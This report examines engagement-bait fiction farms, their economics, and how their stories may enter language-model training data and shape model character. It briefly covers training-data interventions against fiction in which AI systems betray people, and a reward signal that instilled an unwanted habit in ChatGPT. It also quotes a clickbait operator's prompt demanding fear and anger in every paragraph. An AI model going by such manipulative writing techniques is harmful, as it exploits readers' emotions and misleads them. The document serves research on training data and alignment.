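# Engagement-bait fiction farms and their effect on training data and model character

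## What fiction farms publish and how web text reaches a model

A fiction farm publishes formulaic stories in bulk to earn money from clicks, views or shares. The stories are engagement bait, which is text designed to provoke a click, a comment or a share, usually through outrage, pity or suspense. Readers find them mostly on Facebook and X, often with a link to a website full of advertisements. People wrote these stories for years, but many operators now generate them with a language model.

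Developers train language models mainly on text from public web pages, which include the fiction farms' sites. Some of that text may influence a model's story defaults, meaning the names, settings, plots and tone it uses when a request doesn't specify them. It might also affect model character, the model's stable tendencies in tone, values and conduct towards users, because engagement bait is written to play on readers' feelings. How far either happens is an open question. No published study appears to have measured farm fiction in a training corpus, or to have compared otherwise identical models trained with and without it. The existing evidence concerns related kinds of text, some closer to farm fiction than others.

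### The stories

Fiction farms reuse a small number of plots. In one, a wife finds her husband's second phone and says nothing until the anniversary dinner. In another, a stepmother burns a dead woman's letters but misses the one that holds the will, and in another, a shop assistant sneers at a customer in muddy boots who has come to buy the shop. Milder versions replace revenge with invented kindness, as when a waitress pays for an old man's breakfast and learns a week later who he was. The stories are usually told in the first person, and their writers let readers believe they are true.

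A made-up specimen shows the construction:

> My son's fiancée sat me beside the kitchen doors and told the waiter I was "with the staff." I am sixty-eight and I had sewn her veil. I smiled and ate my soup. I did not mention the envelope in my handbag, or what the manager had whispered to me on the stairs. Then she tapped her glass and asked the owner of the hotel to stand up, so that everyone could thank him for the free ballroom. I put down my spoon. (The rest is in the first comment.)

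The reader learns that the narrator has been wronged before learning the town, the year or anyone's name. She is old and polite, and does nothing to make the reader doubt that she is in the right. A reader who had to weigh both sides would be slower to get angry and comment.

The story then delays disclosure. The old woman knows what the manager whispered, and a person telling this story to a friend would probably start with it. She withholds it so that readers keep waiting to find out. The reversal gives them the answer in front of the same witnesses who saw the insult. She owns the hotel, and the bride has just asked her to stand. The full version ends with a moral short enough to share, something like "Be careful whom you seat by the kitchen." The cut-off version stops just before the reversal. By then almost everyone has guessed who owns the hotel, but people click anyway to watch the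 bride find out.

These parts are easy to swap, which makes the stories easy to produce in bulk. An operator can create a new story by changing the hotel to a hospital wing and the envelope to a recording hidden in a child's backpack. The formula even fits in a caption. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) found AI-generated pictures of old people, amputees and infants over the words "No one ever blessed me". This caption keeps only the wronged narrator, and the reader supplies the happy ending by typing a blessing. Another caption in their collection asked for opinions on a first cake, and posts with that phrase gathered more than a million interactions in about four months.

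### How a story earns money

Fiction farms can earn money most directly from the platforms they post on. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays creators for views and engagement through its content monetisation programme. Docot (2026) objected in *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* that creators are paid before any correction appears. X has shared revenue with its users since 2023. To join, an account needs a Premium subscription, at least 500 verified followers and 5 million impressions within three months. X keeps the payment formula secret, but according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, more engagement basically means more money.

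An unknown page can profit from such a scheme only if the platform shows its posts to strangers, and Facebook increasingly does. According to Meta reports cited by DiResta and Goldstein, recommended posts from sources a user had no connection with rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023.

Reported rates of pay vary too much to generalise from any of them. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes an instructor in India who told viewers that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes. Guides to this trade are for sale, so the people who teach it have a reason to quote flattering figures. Influencers told 404 Media, the technology news site where Koebler works, that Instagram videos earned roughly $100 to $120 per million views. Engadget reported that successful Facebook pages earned tens of thousands of dollars a month from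 bonuses and revenue sharing.

Michelle (2026), in *Creator Says AI-Generated Facebook Posts Bring In $10K A Month*, reported on a man in Mississippi who uses AI to help write fictional Facebook posts meant to spark outrage. He says he earns more than $10,000 a month from them. At the Instagram video rate, that would take some 83 to 100 million views a month, so either Facebook pays him much more per view, his audience is enormous, or he is overstating his income.

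An operator can earn money from the same reader a second time by linking to a website that carries adverts. The operator posts the opening of a story under a striking picture and puts a link to the ending in the first comment. DiResta and Goldstein found that spam pages usually put their links there. When a reader follows the link, an automated exchange auctions each advertising slot while the page loads. The winning bidder pays a price quoted per thousand views, and most of the money goes to the site's owner. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, followed links in such comments from pages that made up stories about UK politicians. Many led to longer versions of the stories, alongside adverts for products such as PDF readers. The pages had together bought more than 60 Facebook adverts, which suggests that their owners expected each visitor to bring in more than the visit cost.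 Full Fact could not find out whether Meta was paying the pages as well.

An engagement-bait page can recover its cost from a few readers. In *Inside an AI Slop Factory*, Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) analysed a network of more than 200 websites that they named AutoBait. They work for DoubleVerify, which sells advertisers protection against such sites, but their cost figures come from code that the operators had left exposed. The operators paid about four cents for the picture on each slide of an article, so the pictures for the longest articles, which ran to 56 slides, cost about $2.24. Each slide could hold eight banners, so a reader who clicked through to the end could pass 448 of them, not counting the ones that reloaded every few seconds. If advertisers paid one dollar per thousand banners, five such readers would cover the cost of the pictures.

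Advertisers pay more to reach Americans, as Koebler's instructor pointed out, so an operator in Hanoi or Lagos has good reason to write in English about a Thanksgiving dinner in Ohio. X considered weakening this incentive by giving more weight to impressions from a creator's own part of the world, but its owner, Elon Musk, paused the plan in March 2026, according to Indicator.

Serial fiction apps charge readers instead of advertisers. The app gives away the opening chapters of a romance, stops at a cliffhanger, such as a billionaire learning that he has a child, and sells the next chapter for a few virtual coins. Each chapter costs little, but a serial may run to several hundred chapters.

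An audience is also worth money in itself, and Indicator has documented a market in accounts that already qualify for payment. DiResta and Goldstein studied 125 Facebook pages, 50 of which had changed their names, often from names on an unrelated subject. One had belonged to a touring band with about 9,400 followers. It began posting AI-generated images at the end of December 2023 and gained more than 300,000 followers within a week. Tang and Wikström, communication researchers at Queensland University of Technology, describe creators who run dozens of accounts at once for viewers in different countries, a strategy known as an "account matrix". Others use stories to sell goods. Semafor's *AI fuels a social media marketing scam* (2026) describes AI-generated videos in which teenagers are bullied for selling Christian clothing, with links to buy the clothes.

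This income is unreliable. Engadget found creators whom Meta had begun to penalise for material it used to reward. One of them has filed dozens of small-claims suits against the company. In May 2025, X sued eight Vietnamese creators, accusing them of using fake AI-generated posts and automated comments to collect payments.

### Invented news and invented stories

The public record covers invented news far better than invented stories, although the same operators often publish both. Fact-checkers have done most of the investigating, and they need claims they can verify. One telephone call can refute a post that announces the death of a living cyclist, but a post by an unnamed woman about her unnamed husband gives them nothing to check.

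The Vietnamese page networks show the imbalance. The fullest account in English is *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) by Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site that investigated the networks with the Belgian broadcaster VRT and two Dutch teams. They found over 750 Facebook pages aimed at Belgian and Dutch readers, with almost a million posts in two years. Many of the pages appear to belong to a company called BeeUp, whose chief executive agreed to an on-camera interview. The pages falsely announced the deaths of the Dutch king and the cyclist Eddy Merckx, and some posted about politics. They also carried fictional stories about family relationships, which Lead Stories set aside as relatively benign. This report is concerned with those stories, and the total of almost a million posts is only an upper limit on their number.

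BeeUp seems to be larger than the Belgian and Dutch pages suggest. Phương Linh (2026), in *Bí ẩn 'Hupchao'*, credited the Hanoi company with 1,700 fan pages and 10 million followers, after its Swedish pages caused a stir in Sweden. Lead Stories has found at least 300 similar pages for American readers in its own monitoring, with stories about more than 500 celebrities.

In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) traced 340 pages, again run largely from Vietnam, that had published 355,296 posts since 2025. The posts collected more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or only about 267 per post. The team checked a sample of stories from the network's Canadian news pages, which held 5,894 posts, and judged 54% of the sample false or unsupported. These stories typically combined a real topic with a fabricated quotation, an invented statistic or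 a fictional dramatised account. Some of them are therefore short fiction about politicians, but the 54% figure does not show how many.

The two genres share plots as well as publishers. After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Facebook pages credited Dolly Parton, Elton John and the football coach Sam Pittman with much the same tributes to him. Lead Stories' *Beware Of Fake Fan Pages Spreading False Stories About Your Favorite Celebrities* (2025) traces such posts to a single template with the names swapped. Indicator found another hoax on the same loose network of pages, a version of the kindness plot in which the television host Stephen Colbert adopts "abandoned" twins. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) described a grimmer variant in which pages posted AI-fabricated material about children who died in the Holocaust.

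Operations that publish only stories are much less well documented, and the evidence is mainly what individuals say about themselves. One of these individuals is the Mississippi creator. Another, who says he is 21 and lives in Nigeria, told a journalist in July 2026 that he gives Grok or ChatGPT a prompt, posts the result on X as a thread, and is paid every two weeks. One thread, in the voice of a second wife whose in-laws abuse her, reached 1.5 million views in two days. Both men describe a business that plainly works for them, but their accounts don't show how many others there are or how much text those others publish outside the platforms.

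### The trade before language models

These practices predate AI. In the late 2000s, content mills such as Demand Media paid freelancers a few dollars per article to write about whatever people were searching for online, until Google changed its ranking in 2011 to push such pages down. Social media then offered another source of visitors. According to EDMO, young Macedonians with no interest in Donald Trump's politics ran dozens of websites with sensational pro-Trump stories in 2016 and earned thousands of dollars a month. DiResta and Goldstein treat these sites, which got their readers through Facebook's algorithms and their income through Google's advertising system, as the direct forerunners of the AI image pages. Dutch junk-news sites also did well in those years. Leiden University's *Millions of people like and share junk news on Facebook* (2019) reports that more than 5 million Dutch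 users had liked, shared or commented on at least one of their posts. Lead Stories was writing about Vietnamese spam networks by 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT.

Serial romance apps built their catalogues from the work of human authors, many of them on poor terms, and advertised on Facebook with excerpts that ended on cliffhangers. A training corpus that stops in 2021 would therefore contain almost nothing written by ChatGPT but could still contain a good deal of this genre. So farm-like plots in a model's output did not necessarily come from other models.

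### How much of the text machines write

The firmest evidence comes from AutoBait, because the operators' instructions to the language model were in the websites' code. Their article prompt had blanks for a title, the length of the summary and the number of slides. They told the model to act as an expert clickbait writer, write 50 to 70 words per slide, put the most shocking five to ten slides first, and include "real emotion (fear, anger, shock, relief)" in every paragraph. No human had to edit the text, and Nagornov and colleagues found that it was often nonsensical on a close reading. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), such networks often exist either to steal data and payments from visitors or to collect money from deceived advertisers, and AutoBait fits the second description.

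However, AutoBait published hundred-question quizzes and lists of alarming symptoms, with no narrator or plot. The code shows that operators automate emotional bait on an industrial scale. They probably use the same method for stories, which are no harder to request, but the code doesn't show a fiction farm at work.

That AI wrote the page networks' text is partly an inference. Lead Stories attributes the million Belgian and Dutch posts to mass use of AI tools, which is plausible, but the volume alone does not establish it. A million posts across 750 pages over two years is fewer than two per page per day, a rate that a person with a template and a list of celebrities could keep up. DiResta and Goldstein selected their pages for AI-generated images and wrote only that some of the linked sites appeared to have mostly AI-written text. An AI-text detector, which estimates whether a language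 model wrote or edited a text, could replace such impressions with a percentage. Researchers have produced such estimates for the web at large, but apparently not for farm fiction.

Some operators admit that they generate their stories. Most new operators probably do too, because it costs almost nothing, but the proportion is unknown.

### From a web page to a model

Before a story can enter a model's training text, a crawler usually has to collect it. This program starts from a list of web addresses, downloads each page and follows some of its links to further pages. Large AI companies run their own crawlers and say little about what they collect. Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that a non-profit has been building since 2008.

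Before downloading a page, Common Crawl's crawler checks the site's robots.txt file, where the owner can refuse crawlers. Facebook and X refuse general crawlers and keep much of their content behind a login, so stories that exist only as Facebook posts or X threads are mostly out of Common Crawl's reach. Common Crawl can reach the linked website, because its owner wants visitors from anywhere and doesn't require a login.

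Audience figures for farm stories are therefore a poor guide to what enters training data. An open corpus may include the full text of a web page that eleven people have read and nothing from a thread with 1.5 million views on X. The number of websites behind the social media pages is more informative, and it is often small. The Dutch investigators at JfP found that a handful of administrators ran hundreds of Facebook pages and sent their traffic to about seventy domains. The website also does not always carry the same kind of text as the post. DFRLab's *An inauthentic network of Facebook assets links to fringe news outlets* (2026) describes 45 Romanian pages, with 17.5 million followers, that used nostalgia and lifestyle posts as bait but linked to sensational news sites. A crawler that found those sites would have collected the news but not the bait. For the pages that Full Fact followed,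 by contrast, the website carried a longer version of the story in the post.

Common Crawl may not collect a page even if it can reach it, because it only samples the web and takes more pages from domains that many other sites link to. A farm's new domain may have almost all its incoming links in Facebook comments, which the crawler cannot read, so Common Crawl should collect fewer of its pages. Common Crawl also stores pages as the server sends them, without running their scripts, so it captures little text from sites that load their text by script. From a serial fiction app, it can get at most the free chapters on the public website, which cut off before the ending.

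The platforms' owners don't face these obstacles. Meta and X both have terms that let them train AI on users' public posts. Those posts are potential training text for Meta's models and for Grok, the model built by Musk's company xAI, whether or not anyone else can crawl them.

Next, a text extraction program strips out the menus, adverts and code and keeps what looks like the main text. On an AutoBait page, this would remove the 448 banners. A 56-slide article would be reduced to between 2,800 and 3,920 words of fluent English, if the model that wrote it kept to the length in its instructions. A human visitor recognises such a page as junk largely by its adverts, which are missing from the text that later steps process.

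Deduplication removes repeated documents. Exact copies are easy to find. For near copies, a common method splits each document into overlapping runs of five words and calculates a similarity *J*, the number of runs two documents share divided by the number of distinct runs across the two. Comparing every pair of pages on the web would take too long, so the program gives each document a set of short fingerprints. Each fingerprint has probability *J* of matching between two documents. A widely used setting has 14 groups of eight fingerprints and counts two documents as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁴.

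The formula can be used to estimate how often deduplication catches a template story. A 500-word story has 496 five-word runs. If a celebrity's surname is changed in ten places, each change alters five runs, so the two versions share 446 of 546 runs and *J* is 0.82. The method detects such a pair about 95% of the time. With 25 changes, *J* falls to 0.60 and the chance of detection to about 20%. If a language model writes the story afresh from the same plot, hardly any five-word runs recur, *J* is close to zero, and both versions stay in the corpus. Because deduplication compares wording, it offers some protection against the older farms, which copied stories and swapped names, but very little against an operator who generates each version anew.

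A quality filter then selects which of the remaining pages enter the corpus. It may be a set of rules, such as a minimum length or a limit on repeated lines, or a classifier that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good. Filters differ widely in how much narrative prose they keep.

The surviving text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. For a text of *T* tokens, training reduces the average of −log *p*(token *t* | all earlier tokens) over all positions *t* from 1 to *T*. If a text contains "I put down my spoon", training makes "spoon" slightly more probable after "I put down my". The calculation is the same for a physics paper and a revenge tale, and it does not account for whether a passage is false, manipulative or badly written. Each document counts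 in proportion to its length and to the number of times the developers include it.

Midtraining is a late part of pretraining. The training calculation stays the same, but developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text, often with extra mathematics, code and reference material. They may well exclude a page that passed the first filter.

The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given. Given the first half of the wedding story, it will write a second half. It has no particular tendency to help anyone. Post-training turns it into an assistant through worked examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In preference tuning, developers collect pairs of answers, mark the better one in each pair, and train the model to favour answers like it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes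 high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both methods can strengthen or suppress habits the model learned from web text. They can also add new habits, because the people or models that judge the answers favour some kinds of answer over others. Some developers release the base model along with the finished assistant, so outsiders can compare the two to see which habits were present before post-training. The companies behind the assistants most people use have released only the finished product.

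## Three views of what this text does to models

Researchers disagree about which stage of training determines what users read. Some expect the large volume of web text to noticeably affect the finished assistant. Others think post-training overrides most of that text's influence, and a third group would rather add good text than search for bad text. Few discuss farm fiction by name. Their arguments concern related kinds of text, such as web narrative in general, AI-written pages, stories about AI systems and even solutions to maths problems. This section applies the arguments to farm fiction and presents them in their strongest form, which goes further than most of these researchers would.

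### The crawl leaves its mark

A model lowers its training error by learning whatever helps it predict the next word, and in a fiction farm's story, much of what helps is knowledge of the plot. When a narrator sits through an insult in silence and mentions an envelope in her handbag, a reader who knows the genre expects the envelope to come back and the offender to be shamed in front of witnesses. A model that assigns those events a high probability predicts the next few hundred words better, so training strengthens that tendency. The stories also repeat persuasive techniques, such as withholding a fact or making the narrator faultless, and a model can learn these without anyone labelling them.

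A model may also learn what kind of person writes this way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a hypothesis shared by several research groups. A speaker's traits, values and style persist across documents, so a model that infers them predicts the speaker's text better. On this hypothesis, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many speakers, and post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of them, including whatever values those fragments contain. Some of the fragments could come from storytellers who exploit readers' feelings for money.

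Models might learn about human behaviour especially well from fiction. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that novels show people deciding under emotion, social pressure and missing information, which may make them unusually rich examples of human behaviour. If so, models presumably learn well from farm stories too, but the characters in those stories have one motive each and the lessons are cruder.

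Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, come closest to applying this reasoning to web stories. They mapped narrative features in Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens, and suggested that language models' weak storytelling may partly reflect training mixtures and "not only preference tuning". They wrote that some genres may be common enough to skew models towards particular perspectives and sequences of events. They also warned that someone could use their labels to build a mixture heavy in sensational or manipulative narrative. This would be a worry only if the mixture affects the model, which they did not test.

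Machine-written pages add a feedback loop between models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured the spread of AI text in Common Crawl and concluded that earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones. At the extreme, they expect models to write less like people and more like their predecessors. A fiction farm could make this loop worse, because its operator keeps the prompts that brought in clicks and drops the rest. The next model would then learn from stories selected for attracting clicks, although nobody at the AI company had chosen them.

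The argument depends on the assumption that a model does by default what it has learned to predict, and this is its weakest point. If *g* stands for a genre, the probability of a story given a prompt is

*p*(story | prompt) = Σ *p*(*g* | prompt) × *p*(story | prompt, *g*),

summed over all genres. Reading farm fiction mainly improves the last factor for one genre. Whether a user who types only "write a story" receives a farm story depends on the other factor, the weight of the genre given the prompt. Suppose that farm fiction made up 1% of the stories a base model learned from, and that the prompt gave no hint of genre. About one story in a hundred should then follow the formula. If the user pasted in the first half of the wedding story instead, the weight would be close to one. So a model can know a genre thoroughly and almost never volunteer it. Visokay and colleagues add a related caution,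 which is that the effect of AI text on later models depends on how developers weight crawled text in training.

### Post-training sets the defaults

A base model hardly has a default story. Given "write a story", it might continue with a homework sheet, a forum post or a list of further instructions. Post-training teaches it to respond with a story, but also narrows the range of stories it writes. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reviews evidence that common methods concentrate a model's answers on a single viewpoint instead of reproducing the spread of preferences in the training data.

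The answers that remain after this narrowing need not be the ones that were most common. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for the source of the lighthouse keepers in current assistants' stories. They found them rare in the web text and concluded that models "do not simply mimic the dominant patterns" in their corpora. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that when small models were trained to solve maths problems, reinforcement learning amplified one style of solution and suppressed the others. It usually favoured the style that scored best, which was not always the most frequent.

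OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how such a habit can start. ChatGPT had begun using more and more goblin metaphors. A "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from a general internet trend would have spread fairly evenly. The cause was a reward signal that scored creature metaphors too highly in training for that personality.

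Post-training might remove the qualities that make farm fiction worrying. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one model through its training stages and found that post-training muted conflict and surprise in its stories and increased neutral narration. Engagement bait depends on conflict and surprise. If post-training reliably suppresses both, a developer who dislikes an assistant's stories should examine the preference data and reward signals rather than the web crawl.

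But evidence of narrowing is not enough to support this conclusion, which also requires that post-training would have produced a similar model from a different corpus. A finished model's habits could differ from the average of its corpus and still depend on what the corpus contained. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) draws on experiments with controlled pretraining mixtures to argue that the same post-training can produce different results, depending on what pretraining has made available.

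The causes of the narrowing are also uncertain. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards inoffensive stories. Li and colleagues call their evidence geometric, meaning that it shows where the stories move but not why.

Users also see behavior other than a model's defaults. The AutoBait operators asked for fear, anger and shock in every paragraph and built a business on what the model returned, so post-training had not removed its ability to write this way. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives a possible reason. It identifies directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and finds that post-training changes how the traits are expressed without erasing the directions that pretraining formed.

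### Additions matter more than removals

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) study writing about AI systems and argue for adding text to the training data. When a user asks a base model to act as an AI assistant, the model draws on its expectations of how such assistants behave. Stories in which AI systems betray people make those expectations worse. Deleting the stories removes that influence, but it leaves a model that has read almost nothing about an AI under pressure and has little to go on in a hard case. A document in which an AI considers a harmful act and decides against it supplies both the temptation and the response. In their experiment, adding such documents did more good than filtering out discussion of AI, though filtering also helped.

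Adding documents is also more practical than filtering them out. A filter has to catch nearly every bad document, and it also removes harmless ones. The word list that Tice and colleagues used flagged about 9% of their pretraining data, while the documents they added came to about 1%. They also cite research suggesting that models exposed to toxic text form a clearer internal representation of it, which helps later training suppress it. By the same reasoning, a model trained on thousands of bait stories might be better at recognising one when a worried user pastes it in.

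The Hyperstition project publishes AI-written fiction about helpful AI systems to dilute the fiction in which AI misbehaves. Its founder, Aaron Silverbook, posting as Aaron on the forum LessWrong, wrote that "dilution of pollution is our solution". In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he started from what he admitted were guesses. A training set of about a trillion words might include a billion words of fiction about AI, with the AI misbehaving in 70% of it. That leaves 300 million words about well-behaved AI. A language model can write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so about $7,000 would pay for 3,000 books, enough to double those 300 million words. The well-behaved share of AI fiction would then rise from 30% to 46%, even if no existing text were removed.

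These economics favour fiction farms, which can generate text at the same price as Silverbook and get paid for it. Anyone who tried to dilute farm stories on the open web would have to spend their own money to compete. A developer doesn't have this problem because it can put good stories directly into the training mix and choose the proportions.

It is less clear which stories the developer should add. The documents that Tice and colleagues wrote describe AI assistants, the role the model will later play, whereas farm stories describe brides and stepmothers. Well-made short stories might improve a model's plots but not its honesty, and stories about an honest AI might do the reverse. The Hyperstition novels, for example, are about a supportive AI, and a model trained on them might become kinder but write worse. Silverbook admitted that to a human reader they "still kinda suck", with dropped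 plot threads and stock phrases.

The effect of adding good examples may also wear off. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a small amount of conflicting fine-tuning could cancel the effect of far more text added in midtraining. If this holds generally, good examples help most when post-training encourages the same behavior.

*Special Persona Training* describes a variant of the idea that tries to avoid the influence of bad stories without having to outweigh them. The developer trains a model on stories about a new kind of benevolent being and then tells the model that it is one. In principle, the bad stories could stay in the corpus, because they would be about a different kind of being. Silverbook's team set out to write the stories, although in *Silicon Morality Plays* Silverbook did not really expect the experiment to work.

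Others favor removing this text from training data. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) proposes training a model on a filtered corpus, using that cleaner model to filter the corpus again, and repeating. The proposal is supported by theoretical analysis but has not been tested. It would suit farm fiction better than a word list, since bait stories contain no forbidden words and only a judge with some sense of narrative could identify them. However, a model that had never seen bait might be bad at recognizing it.

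### What to expect from three tests

Three comparisons could help researchers distinguish between these views. They can compare a base model with the finished assistant, models trained on filtered text with models trained on unfiltered text, or a habit's frequency in the corpus with its frequency in the output.

| Test | If the crawl leaves its mark | If post-training sets the defaults | If additions matter most |
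|---|---|---|---|
| Base model against finished model | Farm-like habits appear in the base model and persist, perhaps more weakly | The finished model's habits are rare in the base model, and farm-like habits fade | A base model given good examples starts ahead and keeps some of its lead |
| Filtered against unfiltered training | The finished models tell noticeably different stories | The base models differ, but the finished models hardly do | Filtering helps a little, and good examples help more, even in an unfiltered corpus |
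| Frequency in corpus against frequency in output | The two rise and fall together | They are only loosely related, and a rare habit can dominate | Clear counterexamples matter more than the number of bad examples |

Each test has a flaw. The first assumes that a base model is untouched by post-training, which is increasingly doubtful. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a base model trained only to write books, whose behavior suggested that it had already seen instruction-like data in midtraining. Recent web pages also contain a lot of text by older assistants, so a habit that post-training created in one generation can appear in the next generation's base model. An observer would then attribute the habit to the web crawl, even though it began with a reward signal.

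Comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data is the most informative of the three approaches, because it changes only one thing. It also takes a lot of computing. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips to train each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, which are far smaller than current commercial ones. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) describes a similar test that needs less computing. It compares two small versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on fiction as well. Adding fiction improved predictions of words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles, so fiction does change what a model learns about language. BERT doesn't write stories for users, though, and the comparison cannot show whether such a change would survive post-training.

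The frequency test takes little work, but its results are easy to misread. A habit may be common in both the corpus and the output because readers like it, in which case human writers and preference tuning could have favoured it independently. Researchers also have to choose a sensible denominator. A plot that appears in one web page in 100,000 may appear in one short story in 50, and the second figure is the relevant one when a user asks for a short story.

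### How the views fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears if post-training reweights what a base model can already do. *Neural Thickets* (2026) notes that researchers often interpret certain methods this way, particularly those that penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. In the idealised case, the finished model's probability of giving an answer *y* is proportional to

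*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*),

where *p* is the base model's probability, *r* is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that stories with some habit earn 10*β* more reward than all others. Training then multiplies the odds of the habit by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A habit found in one of every 10,000 base-model stories would appear in 69% of the finished model's stories. Someone who compared the corpus with the output would rightly say that frequency had not predicted the result.

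The habit's starting frequency would still have mattered. If it had started at one story in a million, the same reward would have brought it to only 2%, and if the base model could never produce it, no reward would have created it. Adding text can also work here. Suppose that two habits earn the same high reward, and each starts at one story in 10,000 and ends up in about 41%. If the developer adds enough good examples to make one of them ten times as common in the base model, the other ends up in only about 9% of stories, even though the developer has removed no text.

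Li and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern. Their base model wrote more conflict and surprise than human authors did, which they thought probably reflected emotional genres on the web. Post-training then pushed the same model well below the human level. OpenAI's goblins also fit more than one view. The habit began with a reward, but the model's own outputs, including goblins, then turned up in the data for fine-tuning a later model. If those outputs had been posted on public web pages, a crawler could also have brought them into a later model's training data, though more slowly.

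The formula is a simplification. It describes the end point of one family of methods, and worked examples can teach a model things that its base version would almost never produce. The reward may also depend on the crawl, since developers often build the model that scores answers from a base model trained on the same web data.

### Where they part

Even someone who accepts the reweighting picture has to take a position on several questions:

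- **Does the amount of farm fiction matter, or only its presence?** If the crawl leaves its mark, halving the amount should weaken the habits it teaches. If post-training sets the defaults, a trace may do as much as a flood, provided that the reward favours it.
- **Does a storyteller's conduct carry over to the assistant's?** The hypothesis about fragments of speakers implies that a model could pick up manipulative tendencies from manipulative narrators. But a model may also learn such narrators as characters, which it can portray on request without acting like them towards users.
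- **Does post-training remove a habit or only hide it?** A hidden habit could return when a user asks for a viral post, or after somebody fine-tunes the model for another purpose.
- **Do machine-written stories accumulate?** Each generation could inherit and exaggerate the last one's formulas, or each round of post-training could override most of what came before.
- **What would a filter cost?** A crude one might discard honest first-person stories along with the bait, and with them some of what fiction teaches about people.
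- **Which additions would counteract farm fiction?** The candidates include better short stories, stories about honest AI systems, and bait stories with a commentary that explains the trick. Each would test a different theory of what the bait had taught.

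## How much of it is in crawled training data

Nobody appears to have counted farm fiction in a crawled corpus, but related measurements cover parts of the question. Several teams have estimated how much of the web is AI-written, one team has mapped narrative in a training corpus, and another has reported how many documents in a recent corpus are labeled "Literature". Together, these suggest that roughly between one in 2,000 and one in 250 crawled documents is AI-written literature. Farm fiction only partly overlaps with that category, so there could be more or less of it.

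### AI-written pages in Common Crawl

Visokay and colleagues made the most careful count of AI text. They drew 5.1 million pages from the 71 crawls that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. For each crawl, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which gives a domain a higher score if many well-linked domains link to it. They included every domain in the top tier, which has only about 900, and sampled domains from the other tiers. They then sampled pages at random within each domain. A page was eligible if it had at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), and 58% of the pages in the archive met this threshold.

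In August 2026, language models had written or edited text on an estimated 23.6% of eligible pages, up from about 2% in December 2021. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked tier, which consists mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and on 11.6% of pages in the most-linked tier. It appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. The share was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. Among pages of 300 words or more, it was 30.2%, about twice the share among shorter pages.

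An English-language fiction farm's website probably falls into the higher group on all four counts, since it publishes long pages on a .com domain that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues gave no estimate for pages with all four features, but their model adds the effects on a log-odds scale, and doing the same with their adjusted figures gives roughly 47%. This crude estimate covers every page with these features, including plumbers' blogs and product reviews.

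### How detectors err

An AI-text detector can flag human writing by mistake, and it can miss AI writing. If *f* is the share of human pages it flags and *s* the share of AI pages it catches, and the true share of AI pages is *θ*, then it will flag a share

*q* = *θs* + (1 − *θ*)*f*, so that *θ* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Anyone who knows both error rates can therefore work back from the flags to the true share.

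Visokay and colleagues used two detectors. Open Pangram is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Binoculars, which they ran only on pages with some English, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. To find *f*, they ran both on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web held almost no AI text, so nearly every flag had to be a mistake. They set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in benchmark tests, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in the old crawls. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests page templates triggered some of them. As a check, the team ran a commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged.

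They measured *s* on four benchmarks that label which text is AI-written. On one of these, Open Pangram caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text. Uncorrected flag rates are too high when AI text is rare and too low when it is common. With *f* at 4.5% and *s* at 72%, a raw flag rate of 5% means that less than 1% of pages contain AI text, while a raw rate of 25% means that about 30% do.

The full model makes this kind of correction for each combination of language, page length, link tier and domain ending, and weights each combination by its number of pages in the crawl. It also treats the error rates as uncertain.

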